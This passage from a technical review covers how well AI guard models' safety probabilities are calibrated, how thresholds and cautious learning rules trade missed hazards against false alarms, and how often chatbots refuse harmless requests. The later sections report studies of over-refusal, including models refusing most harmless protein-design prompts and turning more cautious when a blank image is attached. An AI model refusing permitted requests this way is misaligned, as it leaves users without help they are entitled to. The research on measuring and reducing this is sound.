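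Calibration is also different from ranking, which is commonly measured by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. Halving all of a calibrated model's scores leaves its AUC unchanged but makes its probabilities too low. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that a model can also have an ECE of zero if it gives every item the same score, equal to the overall share of positive cases. In the two-bin example, that model would score everything 0.107 and be useless as a filter. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), penalises both faults.

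### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

The first broad study of guard models was Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The guards they tested are language models that reply with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before replying, the model gives every word it could use a numerical score, z. Liu and colleagues took the scores of the two relevant words and rescaled them to add up to 1:

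p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

Six of the models can screen both prompts and answers: three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, two versions of Aegis Guard, and WildGuard. The other three, MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project, screen only answers. The datasets included ordinary chatbot conversations, harmful requests, harmless prompts with alarming words, and test items from BeaverTails and Safe RLHF.

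Every model had an average ECE above 10%. The lowest averages were WildGuard's 14.4% for prompts and MD-Judge's 11.4% for answers. On one prompt dataset, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence, well above their accuracy. ECE also varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests, which suggests that it classified most of those requests as safe with high confidence.

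However, the models were not always overconfident. On jailbreaks, prompts rewritten to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% despite an F1 score of 92.8%. F1 reflects both missed hazards and false alarms. A score that high means at least 86.6% of the labels were right, so overconfidence could account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If both figures come from the same predictions, the rest must come from correct labels that WildGuard gave with too little confidence.

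Some guard models also judged the prompt when they should have judged the chatbot's answer. Liu and colleagues replaced the answer with a blank space, which is always harmless. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, but only 16% after an unsafe one. Some human raters in DICES made the same mistake.

### Two ways to recalibrate

Temperature scaling divides the difference between the two word scores by a number T, which researchers choose using labelled data. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.01 becomes 0.09. A probability of 0.5 stays the same, so decisions don't change if the threshold is 0.5. They can change at other thresholds. With a cautious τ of 0.05, the system would show an item scored 0.01 before scaling but block it afterwards. Because scaling moves high and low probabilities toward 0.5 symmetrically,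 it cannot correct a model that is overconfident only in its "safe" predictions.

Contextual calibration corrects a classifier's built-in bias without labelled data. Researchers give the classifier a blank input, treat the probabilities it outputs as its bias, and divide them out. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank prompt a 0.905 probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds that any prompt is unsafe by 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5. For example, it raises an unsafe probability of 0.05 to 0.33.

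Neither temperature scaling nor contextual calibration fixed the miscalibration. For temperature scaling, Liu and colleagues chose the temperature T on one dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered average ECE on answers for eight of the nine models, but by at most 3.3 percentage points, and raised it for MD-Judge. Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for five of six models, by at most 2.9 points, but made most models worse on answers.

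Contextual calibration can go wrong, as it did with WildGuard. The model gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 and flags any prompt that originally had an unsafe probability above 0.005. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests, where flagging everything is correct, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

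Temperature scaling helped much more in Hu's study. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, and this reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for general-purpose models. The two studies tested different models, but the gain was more likely larger because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mix of data. A developer who wants similar gains needs labelled items from the system's own traffic. Half of Hu's items were harmful, so the developer would also have to adjust for the smaller share of harmful items in ordinary use.

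### Newer guards

On tests that did not overlap with their training data, the four dedicated guards in Hu's comparison were still better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with an average ECE of 0.13 against 0.205. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

Changes to training have also improved calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. This reduced Llama Guard's ECE on BeaverTails by 35–40%, but left it at 0.23 for the larger of two models and 0.26 for the smaller.

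*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE of 13 guards on seven datasets. The table compares it with three others. The F1 and ranking scores leave out one dataset that contains only harmless prompts. The ranking score summarises performance over all thresholds.

| Guard | Average ECE | F1 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
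| LLaDA-Guard | 0.0875 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0951 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| WildGuard | 0.1091 | 84.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest version | 0.1384 | 82.8 | 94.1 |

Qwen3Guard ranked items best but had the least reliable probabilities of the four classifiers. WildGuard nearly matched LLaDA-Guard on F1 and ranking, but its probabilities were less reliable. About half of the ECE gap between those two comes from the dataset of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. On BeaverTails, all three versions of Qwen3Guard had lower ECE than LLaDA-Guard.

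Lek and colleagues also measured overconfident errors, the share of all items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate and Qwen3Guard a substantially higher one. These errors matter especially for systems that send uncertain cases to a person, because a wrong answer given with 95% confidence never reaches the reviewer.

LLaDA-Guard works differently from an ordinary guard, which reads the text and predicts one word, the verdict. LLaDA-Guard asks whether the text is easier to predict if it is safe or if it is unsafe:

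1. It covers a random 15% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words).
2. It estimates the probability of the covered tokens twice, once with the label "safe" in view and once with "unsafe".
3. It repeats this with other tokens covered and averages the results into a score, s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).
4. It converts the score into a probability, σ(s).

If the text is 7.4 times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe", s is 2 and the probability that the text is unsafe is 0.88. This probability assumes that half of all items are unsafe, so it needs the same adjustment where unsafe items are rarer.

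Lek and colleagues argue that a guard trained only on the verdict can rely on a few telltale words, whereas LLaDA-Guard has to account for the whole text. They tested this by attaching the same safe answer first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. The share of answers classified as unsafe rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. It barely rose for two ordinary guards with separate instructions for prompts and answers, so this fault has a simpler remedy. The researchers also had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly, and it classified less accurately. They did not report calibration for that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low ECE comes from the scoring method.

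Another approach is to train on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of an answer from its first few tokens. Its training target is the share of unsafe endings when the chatbot finishes each answer 16 times. On one dataset, ProbGuard's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best competing method. But another model judged which endings were unsafe, so the result shows agreement with that model rather than with people. Sixteen endings are also too few to measure a small risk directly. If the true risk is 1%, all 16 will be safe 85% of the time, so ProbGuard has to learn such risks from many similar answers.

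### When the language changes

A model's scores can all shift in a new language while their ranking stays the same. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three chatbots in 23 languages. The chatbots refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer.

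The researchers looked for the cause in the chatbots' internal activity. They averaged this activity separately for harmful and harmless requests in the well-resourced languages, and used the difference between the two averages to score how harmful each new request was. In most of the other languages, harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85. But they scored lower overall than harmful requests in the well-resourced languages, so fewer reached the level at which the chatbot refuses.

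Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on this internal activity and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. When the classifier flagged a request, they strengthened the harmfulness signal inside the chatbot. This raised harmful refusals to 67.2% in the six languages with the least training text, while harmless refusals averaged 12.7%. The harmful requests that still got through had two causes:

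| Chatbot | Classifier called the request harmless | Classifier flagged it, but the chatbot still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen | 32.2% | 67.8% |

A lower threshold could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but few of Qwen's. The first column is an upper limit on the failures this could fix, because a threshold low enough to catch every one of those requests would also flag many harmless ones. The classifier had already flagged two-thirds of the requests behind Qwen's failures, so a filter that blocked flagged requests outright would have stopped those.

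In other cases the classifier fails to rank harmful content above harmless content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested guards on hateful statements without slurs and harmless statements that resemble hate speech. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard, had an AUC of 0.87 in English but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, where 0.5 is chance. Native speakers did far better on the same cases. The test was hard for these guards, which were built to screen requests to chatbots, but no threshold can make a filter useful when its ranking is close to random. A developer should measure the AUC in each language before collecting examples to move the threshold.

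### Cost-model scores and a changing policy

A cost model trained partly on comparisons needs its own calibration test. Dai and colleagues treat σ(C) as the probability that a rater would mark an answer unsafe, but the comparisons also affect the cost C. Suppose raters would mark answer A unsafe 10% of the time. Training on labels alone would give A a cost of −2.2, since σ(−2.2) is about 0.10. Suppose also that 95% of raters consider A more harmful than a milder answer whose cost is fixed at −3. Training on that comparison alone would put A's cost near zero. With equal weight on both terms, the best-fitting cost is −1.33, which gives a probability of 0.21, about twice the true rate.

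A developer can correct the scores afterwards by fitting a and b in σ(aC + b) to a sample of binary labels. This method, called Platt scaling, can move the boundary as well as stretch the scores, while temperature scaling can only stretch them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the difference between two answers' scores gave well-calibrated predictions of which answer people would choose, on data like the training data. But this difference does not give the probability that either answer is unsafe. The model was also less accurate at choosing between two high-scoring answers, the kind a chatbot is trained to produce.

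Calibration can drift as the policy learns. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when a reward model is too limited to match people's judgments everywhere, the version fitted to the original policy's answers is generally no longer the best fit once the policy changes, even with unlimited labels for the original answers. Training can also make the answers that a model misjudges more common. Suppose 2 of every 100 answers scored 0.02 contain dangerous advice that the cost model doesn't recognise. If training makes such answers five times as common while the other 98 stay the same, about 9% of the answers with that score are now dangerous.

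A guard's calibration can also vary with the chatbot it screens. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8% on one chatbot's answers and 39.4% on another's, even though both chatbots were answering jailbreak prompts from the same collection.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training, but on mathematics, where an answer key shows which answers are correct. They calibrated a judge with 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept it fixed while a small language model trained on its scores for 100 steps. On the 25,600 answers produced during training, the judge's ECE was 0.074, and the gap between its scores and the truth stayed stable. The judge's underlying model had an ECE of 0.141 when the researchers read its confidence from the answer words, as guard studies do.

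The judge did worse on problems that the small model usually failed. On these, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, while the true rate was 0.17. A cost model with the same weakness would overestimate the chance that answers are safe on topics where most are unsafe. Since safety has no answer key, a developer can detect this only by having people label random samples of the policy's latest answers.

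### When raters split 60 to 40

The studies so far score each prediction against a single correct label. If 60% of raters call a reply safe and 40% call it unsafe, a developer could calibrate the model to the majority label, to an expert's label or to the share of raters who called it unsafe.

Calibrating to the majority label penalises a model for representing disagreement accurately. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. A perfect predictor would give the exact share of votes for each answer. Its top answer would always match the majority, but its confidence would average only 75%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.25. RoBERTa, a real language model, had an ECE of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated. Temperature scaling cut that to 0.03 but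 reduced RoBERTa's average distance from the human vote shares only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Recalibration can make a model's confidence match raters' votes less closely. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an artificial example in which raters split 70 to 30 on one group of items and the rest are unambiguous. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised ECE against randomly drawn individual votes from 6.26% to 9.64%. Every item in the ambiguous group had the same majority label, so scaling pushed the model's confidence on those items toward 100% when it should have been 70%.

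That harm is avoidable. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) recalibrated a model that rates the severity of cyberbullying and brought its predictions much closer to the spread of raters' labels. A correction fitted only to majority labels produced about nine-tenths of the improvement, probably because the original model was so overconfident that almost any reduction in its confidence helped.

Vote shares also need to be calibrated before they can be read as probabilities of harm. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines the condition: among questions where an option gets 60% of the votes, it must be correct 60% of the time. Suppose 10% of items are unsafe and five raters err independently, each missing 30% of unsafe items and flagging 5% of safe ones. An item with three "unsafe" votes out of five (60%) then has a 97% chance of being unsafe. With two votes the chance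 is 41%, and with one it is 1.5%.

The choice of target also changes the threshold. Suppose a model exactly predicts the share of raters who would call each reply unsafe, and experts call replies unsafe twice as often as raters do. For each target, the table shows the probability assigned to a reply that 40% of raters call unsafe, and the share of raters at which the system should start blocking.

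| Calibration target | Probability for a 40% reply | Blocking starts at, cost ratio 1 | Blocking starts at, cost ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a very large panel | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Majority of five raters | 0.32 | 50% | 25% |
| Share of raters | 0.40 | 50% | 10% |
| Expert label | 0.80 | 25% | 5% |

With a very large panel, the majority label is certain to be "safe" whenever fewer than half of the raters object, so raising the cost ratio has no effect. With five raters, a minority view sometimes wins the vote by chance, so the label is uncertain and the threshold is lower. At a cost ratio of 9, a developer who trains on majority labels from five raters will show replies that up to a quarter of readers find offensive, while believing the limit is a tenth.

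Developers can calibrate to the share of raters without a large panel for every item. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as the full distribution for fitting a temperature, because the votes average out over many items. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) trains a small additional model to predict how a crowd would split and uses it to adjust a classifier trained on majority labels. Both methods need some individual votes, which developers lose if they keep only the majority label.

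## Tests of cautious thresholds and what they cost

The most cautious rule for an agent is to avoid any action that the labels leave in doubt. The SABRE algorithm follows this rule. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) illustrate it in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* with a cleaning robot that must never roll off a staircase or over an electrical cord, even while learning to vacuum.

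### Acting only where every candidate agrees

SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety functions, each of which marks every action in every state as safe or unsafe. It discards the candidates that contradict human labels. The robot may take an action only if all the remaining candidates mark it safe. Otherwise it does something known to be safe, such as standing still. In its early episodes, the robot uses permitted actions to look for states where the candidates disagree. Between episodes, a person labels the doubtful actions in those states, and the set of permitted actions grows.

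Suppose speed is the only danger, and the candidates are all the possible speed limits. If a person has labelled 3 km/h safe and 10 km/h unsafe, any limit in between is still possible, so the robot stays at 3 km/h. It can ask whether 6 km/h is safe without driving that fast.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE in a small artificial environment over 7,000 episodes. It took no unsafe actions and needed labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard algorithm that ignored safety took many unsafe actions and ended with a similar reward. SABRE's caution slowed it down, because it earned negative rewards early on while it learned which actions were safe.

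The guarantee assumes that the labels contain no errors and that one of the candidates is correct. In the speed example, suppose the true limit is 5 km/h and the person mistakenly labels 8 km/h safe. That label rules out every limit below 8, including the true one, so the robot may drive at 8. It won't ask about 6 or 7, because those speeds are safe under every remaining candidate. Someone who misses 1% of hazards at random has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 labelled hazards. Mistakenly labelling 4 km/h unsafe would keep the robot below that speed permanently.

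### A warning threshold from a few dozen failures

A developer can also accept a small rate of missed hazards and try to control it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) do this for drones in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches simulated flights and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The drone's position, orientation and velocity at that moment form an error state. In later flights, a warning sounds whenever the drone comes within a distance r of any recorded error state.

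Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data, supplies r:

1. For each of the N error states, measure the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, ε, and multiply N + 1 by 1 − ε. Round up to get a position in the list, and use the distance at that position as r.

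With 25 error states and ε at 20%, r is the 21st-smallest distance. If new failures arise in the same way as the old ones, the next one is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that its distance exceeds r is at most 20%.

A 5% cap on misses needs only 19 failures here, compared with 59 for the umbrella algorithm for Neyman–Pearson classification, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over many repeated data collections, and the miss rate for a single dataset can be higher. In the simpler form of conformal prediction, which sets the threshold on separate data, a threshold based on 19 failures has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of hazards.

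The method puts no limit on false alarms. With a poor measure of distance, r could be so large that the warning sounded constantly, and the guarantee on misses would still hold. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also recording safe states and subtracting the distance to the nearest one. In simulated drone flights around obstacles that the planner had no information about, this gave fewer false alarms than using only unsafe or only safe states.

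The drone originally crashed in 52% of those flights. With 25 error states and ε at 20%, it had no collisions in 50 test flights with the warning system, although warnings were frequent. Preventing crashes while still reaching the goal was harder. The researchers set ε to 10% and compared several ways to change the drone's behaviour:

| Response to the suspected unsafe region | Flights with a collision |
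|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Planner must avoid the region | 32% |
| Planner pays a smaller penalty for entering it | 30% |
| Planner switches to a backup that steers toward an earlier safe flight | 14% |

Avoiding the region helped less than using the backup because the threshold came from the original policy's failures. A drone that avoids the region fails in new places, in this case near the corners of obstacles. With the backup, the drone flies as before until a warning, so the threshold still fits its behaviour up to that point.

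A member of the research team then reviewed 100 simulated flights through a model of a real room and flagged 52 as unsafe, for reasons such as flying too low over a table or through a ladder. The team chose ε = 0.096 for a target failure rate of 5%, since 0.52 × 0.096 ≈ 0.05. In 30 real flights over six routes, the modified drone avoided some of the behaviour that the reviewer had flagged.

In the guarantee, "unsafe" means judged unsafe by the person who stopped the flights. If that person notices only 70% of hazards and the system never warns about the rest, a 5% miss rate on the noticed hazards is a 33.5% miss rate on all hazards. The data must also cover the conditions in which the system is used. When Feldman and colleagues collected failures only from flights that started on one side of the room, the system missed more hazards as starts from the other side became common. When a quarter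 of the collected failures came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target.

If two people label the flights, the researchers suggest building a region for each person and checking how well it covers the other person's error states. Poor coverage indicates that the two disagree about what is unsafe. The system can then warn whenever the drone enters either region, which takes both views into account but, like the "any rater" rule, adds false alarms.

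### Certifying the training data

An agent can also learn entirely from recorded behaviour, in which case the developer can try to remove unsafe examples before training. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, offer a statistical guarantee on what remains. Their method uses comparative safety labels to score the data and a small set of binary labels to check the result:

1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A neural network learns from these comparisons to score single states.
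2. Each trajectory, a recording of one complete episode, gets the average score of its states.
3. The labeller judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen trajectories exceeded its cost budget. Those that did count as unsafe.
4. A statistical test checks whether the safest-scoring 15% of trajectories could be more than 25% unsafe. If the test rules this out, the method tries a larger selection, and it continues until a test fails.
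5. The method certifies the last selection that passed. If even the first one fails, it refuses to certify and returns a small, conservative selection without a guarantee.
6. A policy learns to imitate the selected trajectories.

About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the first selection. In a large dataset, the test passes only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. If a quarter of the selection were really unsafe, the test would still pass just under 10% of the time, which is the risk of a false certificate that Haroon and Fleming allow.

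The tests covered 15 simulated tasks, in which robots move, steer toward goals or press buttons. The policies stayed within budget on 12 tasks, but the method issued certificates on only four. The other eight successes came from the uncertified fallback. The table compares the method with imitating all the recorded data. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Budget | Reward and cost, all data | Reward and cost, selected data | Certified |
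|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 2,596 and 106 | 2,124 and 3 | Yes |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 17.5 and 36.9 | 7.2 and 8.7 | Yes |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 15.6 and 22.4 | 8.5 and 7.9 | Yes |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 7.5 and 50.9 | −0.1 and 14.3 | No |
| Swimmer | 20 | 120 and 92 | 116 and 59 | No |

The reward lost to caution varied widely. On HalfCheetah, caution removed nearly all of the cost and less than a fifth of the reward. On CarGoal1, imitating everything already kept the cost within budget, so the selection nearly halved the reward unnecessarily. In a separate set of tasks, a simulated drone's cost fell to zero, but its reward fell from 383 to 42. Haroon and Fleming note that their method cannot detect this kind of collapse.

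The certificate covers only the selected data, not the policy trained on them. In Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected data were unsafe, yet the policy that imitated them incurred almost three times its cost budget. A simpler method could also have produced a safer score. A classifier trained directly on 200 binary labels kept 11 tasks within budget, only one fewer, but training it used up the labels that would otherwise have been used to test the selection.

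Certificates are also less trustworthy on tasks where the method rarely issues them. Haroon and Fleming redrew the 200 labels 2,000 times for each trained scorer. On PointGoal1, the method issued a certificate in 65% of draws, and 7% of those certificates were false. On Ant, it issued one in fewer than 1% of draws, and every certificate was false. The 10% limit still held because it applies to all draws, including those where the method refused to issue a certificate.

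### When the test labels are wrong

All the labels in these experiments came from the simulator's cost function. To imitate careless raters, Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the comparisons. The scores became less accurate, and on Swimmer the share of selected trajectories that were safe fell by 38 percentage points. But the rate of false certificates never exceeded 10% and reached it only once. Errors in the comparisons make the method refuse more often or select worse data, but it still tests whatever it selects against the 200 binary labels.

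The researchers kept those 200 labels free of errors, which human labellers could not do. The earlier formula for class-conditional noise shows what would happen otherwise. If a fraction u of the selection is truly unsafe, labellers mark a fraction (1−μ−ν)u + ν as unsafe. The test limits this marked fraction to 25%, so the true fraction can be as high as

u = (0.25 − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If labellers miss 30% of unsafe trajectories and raise no false alarms, a certified limit of 25% on the fraction labelled unsafe allows a true unsafe fraction of up to 35.7%. If they also raised false alarms on 5% of safe trajectories, the limit on the true fraction would fall to 30.8%, because some of the errors would offset each other. If they raised those false alarms but missed nothing, it would be 21.1%, and the method would refuse more often than it should.

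A developer who knows the miss rate can compensate by lowering the limit on the fraction of trajectories marked unsafe. At a 30% miss rate with no false alarms, the right limit is 17.5%. Fewer datasets would then pass, because only two of the 30 labelled trajectories in the first selection could be marked unsafe, compared with four before.

The calculation assumes that labellers miss the same share of hazards inside the selection as elsewhere. This is optimistic if the same people also supply the comparisons, because trajectories with hazards they overlook will tend to get good scores, enter the selection and then pass the test. If labellers miss 60% of the unsafe trajectories in the selection, a selection certified as 25% unsafe can actually be 62.5% unsafe.

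### Over-refusal in current chatbots

For chatbots, the main drawback of caution is over-refusal. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 5,914 harmless prompts, mostly from public over-refusal tests, to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The classic test sets were close to saturated, leaving little over-refusal to measure.

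Refusals near the boundary were unstable. Jordan took the prompts that a model had refused, excluding clearly harmful ones, and sent each one four more times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew both refusals and other replies. Jordan separately counted requests that a provider's safety classifier blocked. Users experience these blocks as refusals too, so a test that examines only what the model writes will undercount refusals.

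Earlier turns in a conversation can also change whether a model answers. Jordan wrote 60 questions that ask for a negative opinion, such as which institution of some kind deserves a particular criticism. The table shows how often three models answered these questions when asked with no earlier turns, after a harmless factual question, and after refusing a more extreme version of the same request.

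| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a more extreme request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

All nine models that Jordan tested this way answered less often after a harmless question. Most over-refusal tests send each prompt in a new conversation, so they may underestimate refusals in longer chats. Jordan chose questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, and people can disagree about whether refusing them is a false alarm.

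Over-refusal is much more common in specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in groups of three that describe the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. The strictest model refused at least 84% of the harmless prompts, even if every prompt it answered was harmless.

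The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of caution. A model that refuses only the riskiest third of prompts has a refusal rate of 33%, and so does one that refuses a random third. Weidener and colleagues therefore also use Youden's J, the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, which is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting risky prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones.

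Youden's J gives equal weight to one percentage point of missed hazards and one of false alarms, so the weight it gives to each individual error depends on how common unsafe requests are. If half of all requests are unsafe, a missed hazard counts as much as a false alarm, but if 1% are, it counts 99 times as much. RefusalBench assigns risk by the protein rather than the purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment, so some refusals in the riskiest group may be false alarms too.

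### What a blank image does to the threshold

In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that adding a blank image to requests made three of four commercial models much more cautious, even though the image gave no information about the request. They attached the same image to every request and left the text unchanged. The test used 100 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and 100 harmful ones from a matching set. None of the four models was its maker's newest.

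The break-even cost ratio is the ratio at which the harm prevented just makes up for the extra refusals:

break-even ratio = [(1 − π)/π] × (rise in harmless refusals / fall in harmful answers)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful. The last three columns apply the formula to the measured changes.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Break-even, π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
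|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% | 2.8 | 26 | 281 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% | 3.8 | 35 | 380 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% | 6.8 | 61 | 673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% | No clear change | | |

The ratio depends much more on how common harmful requests are than on the model. It varies by a factor of 2.4 across models, while lowering π from 50% to 1% multiplies it by 99 for every model. At π = 1%, the image makes Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse about 280 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the prevented harm would be.

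Attaching the image raised refusals of ordinary, neutral requests by at most two percentage points in three of the four models. Such requests barely affect the trade-off, so for those models π should be close to the share of harmful requests among sensitive requests, which is probably higher than the share in all traffic. The measured benefits are also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini's ratio depends on a difference of five harmful answers out of 100, which chance could explain.

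The blank image made some models refuse more harmless requests with almost no gain in safety. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with downloadable weights, refused 29 percentage points more of the sensitive but harmless requests, although it already answered only 2% of the harmful ones. On Pixtral-12B, another such model, the image raised the success rate of harmful requests from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced the added refusals by only 6 to 12 points on three commercial models and increased them by 32 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A threshold that a developer sets using text alone can therefore change considerably when users attach images.

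### Alternatives to a yes-or-no decision

A system with more than two options doesn't have to choose between a full answer and a refusal. It can send an uncertain request to a person or give a partial answer. Suppose the cost ratio is 9 and a review costs a fifth as much as a false alarm. The reviewer misses 30% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of safe requests. A partial answer leaves 20% of the harm of a full answer to an unsafe request, and when the request is safe, it costs 30% as much as a refusal. The expected costs, with one false alarm as the unit, are:

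| Probability that the request is unsafe | Full answer | Refusal | Review | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

At 10%, a full answer and a refusal have the same loss, and either alternative to them cuts that loss by about half. A full answer still has the lowest loss at 2%, and a refusal has the lowest at 50%.

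The value of review depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. Consulting a perfect reviewer would be better than answering or refusing outright at any risk between 2% and 80%. For a reviewer who makes the errors in the example, the range narrows to between 4% and 21%. Review also takes time. SABRE's robot can wait for labels between episodes, but a chatbot user may not wait for an answer, and a drone near an obstacle cannot wait.

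Partial answers are already common. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models hedged but still helped with the riskiest biology prompts, which a count of refusals can't show. Hedging reduces harm only if the answer leaves out the dangerous part, because a complete protocol is just as useful to an attacker with a warning attached. Jordan's results suggest it would be better to draw the line between explanations and usable material, such as instructions or code. When 265 refused requests for usable material were changed to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263 of them. A chatbot could offer the explanation without waiting for the user to rephrase, although for some subjects the explanation is dangerous too.

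A chatbot can also write several answers and avoid those that divide raters. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, replace an answer's average rating with

V = −(1/β) log(average of e^(−βR))

where R is one person's rating and β sets the strength of the caution. V equals the average when everyone agrees, and it falls as the ratings spread out, with low ratings having the most influence. Another version first finds the answers whose V is close to the best and then picks the one with the least disagreement.

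In tests with human raters, that version's answers scored 8.08 on average, compared with 7.56 for answers chosen by their average score alone. The gain was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement and 1.04 on the fifth with the most. One likely reason caution raised even the average is that a mean of a few ratings is less reliable when those ratings are far apart, so the highest mean often belongs to an answer that happened to get generous raters. When several ratings per answer are unavailable, Zou and colleagues measure how much a reward model's score changes when they rephrase the answer. This substitute had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement.

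The ratings measured general satisfaction, and applying the same rule to safety could increase over-refusal. Suppose three raters score advice on avoiding an overdose at 9, 9 and 3, and all score a polite refusal at 6. The advice has the higher average, 7 against 6. But with β = 1, its V is only 4.1, below the refusal's 6, so the chatbot refuses. With β = 0.1, its V is 6.6, so the chatbot gives the advice. The choice of β therefore determines how much weight one objector gets, much as a voting rule does.
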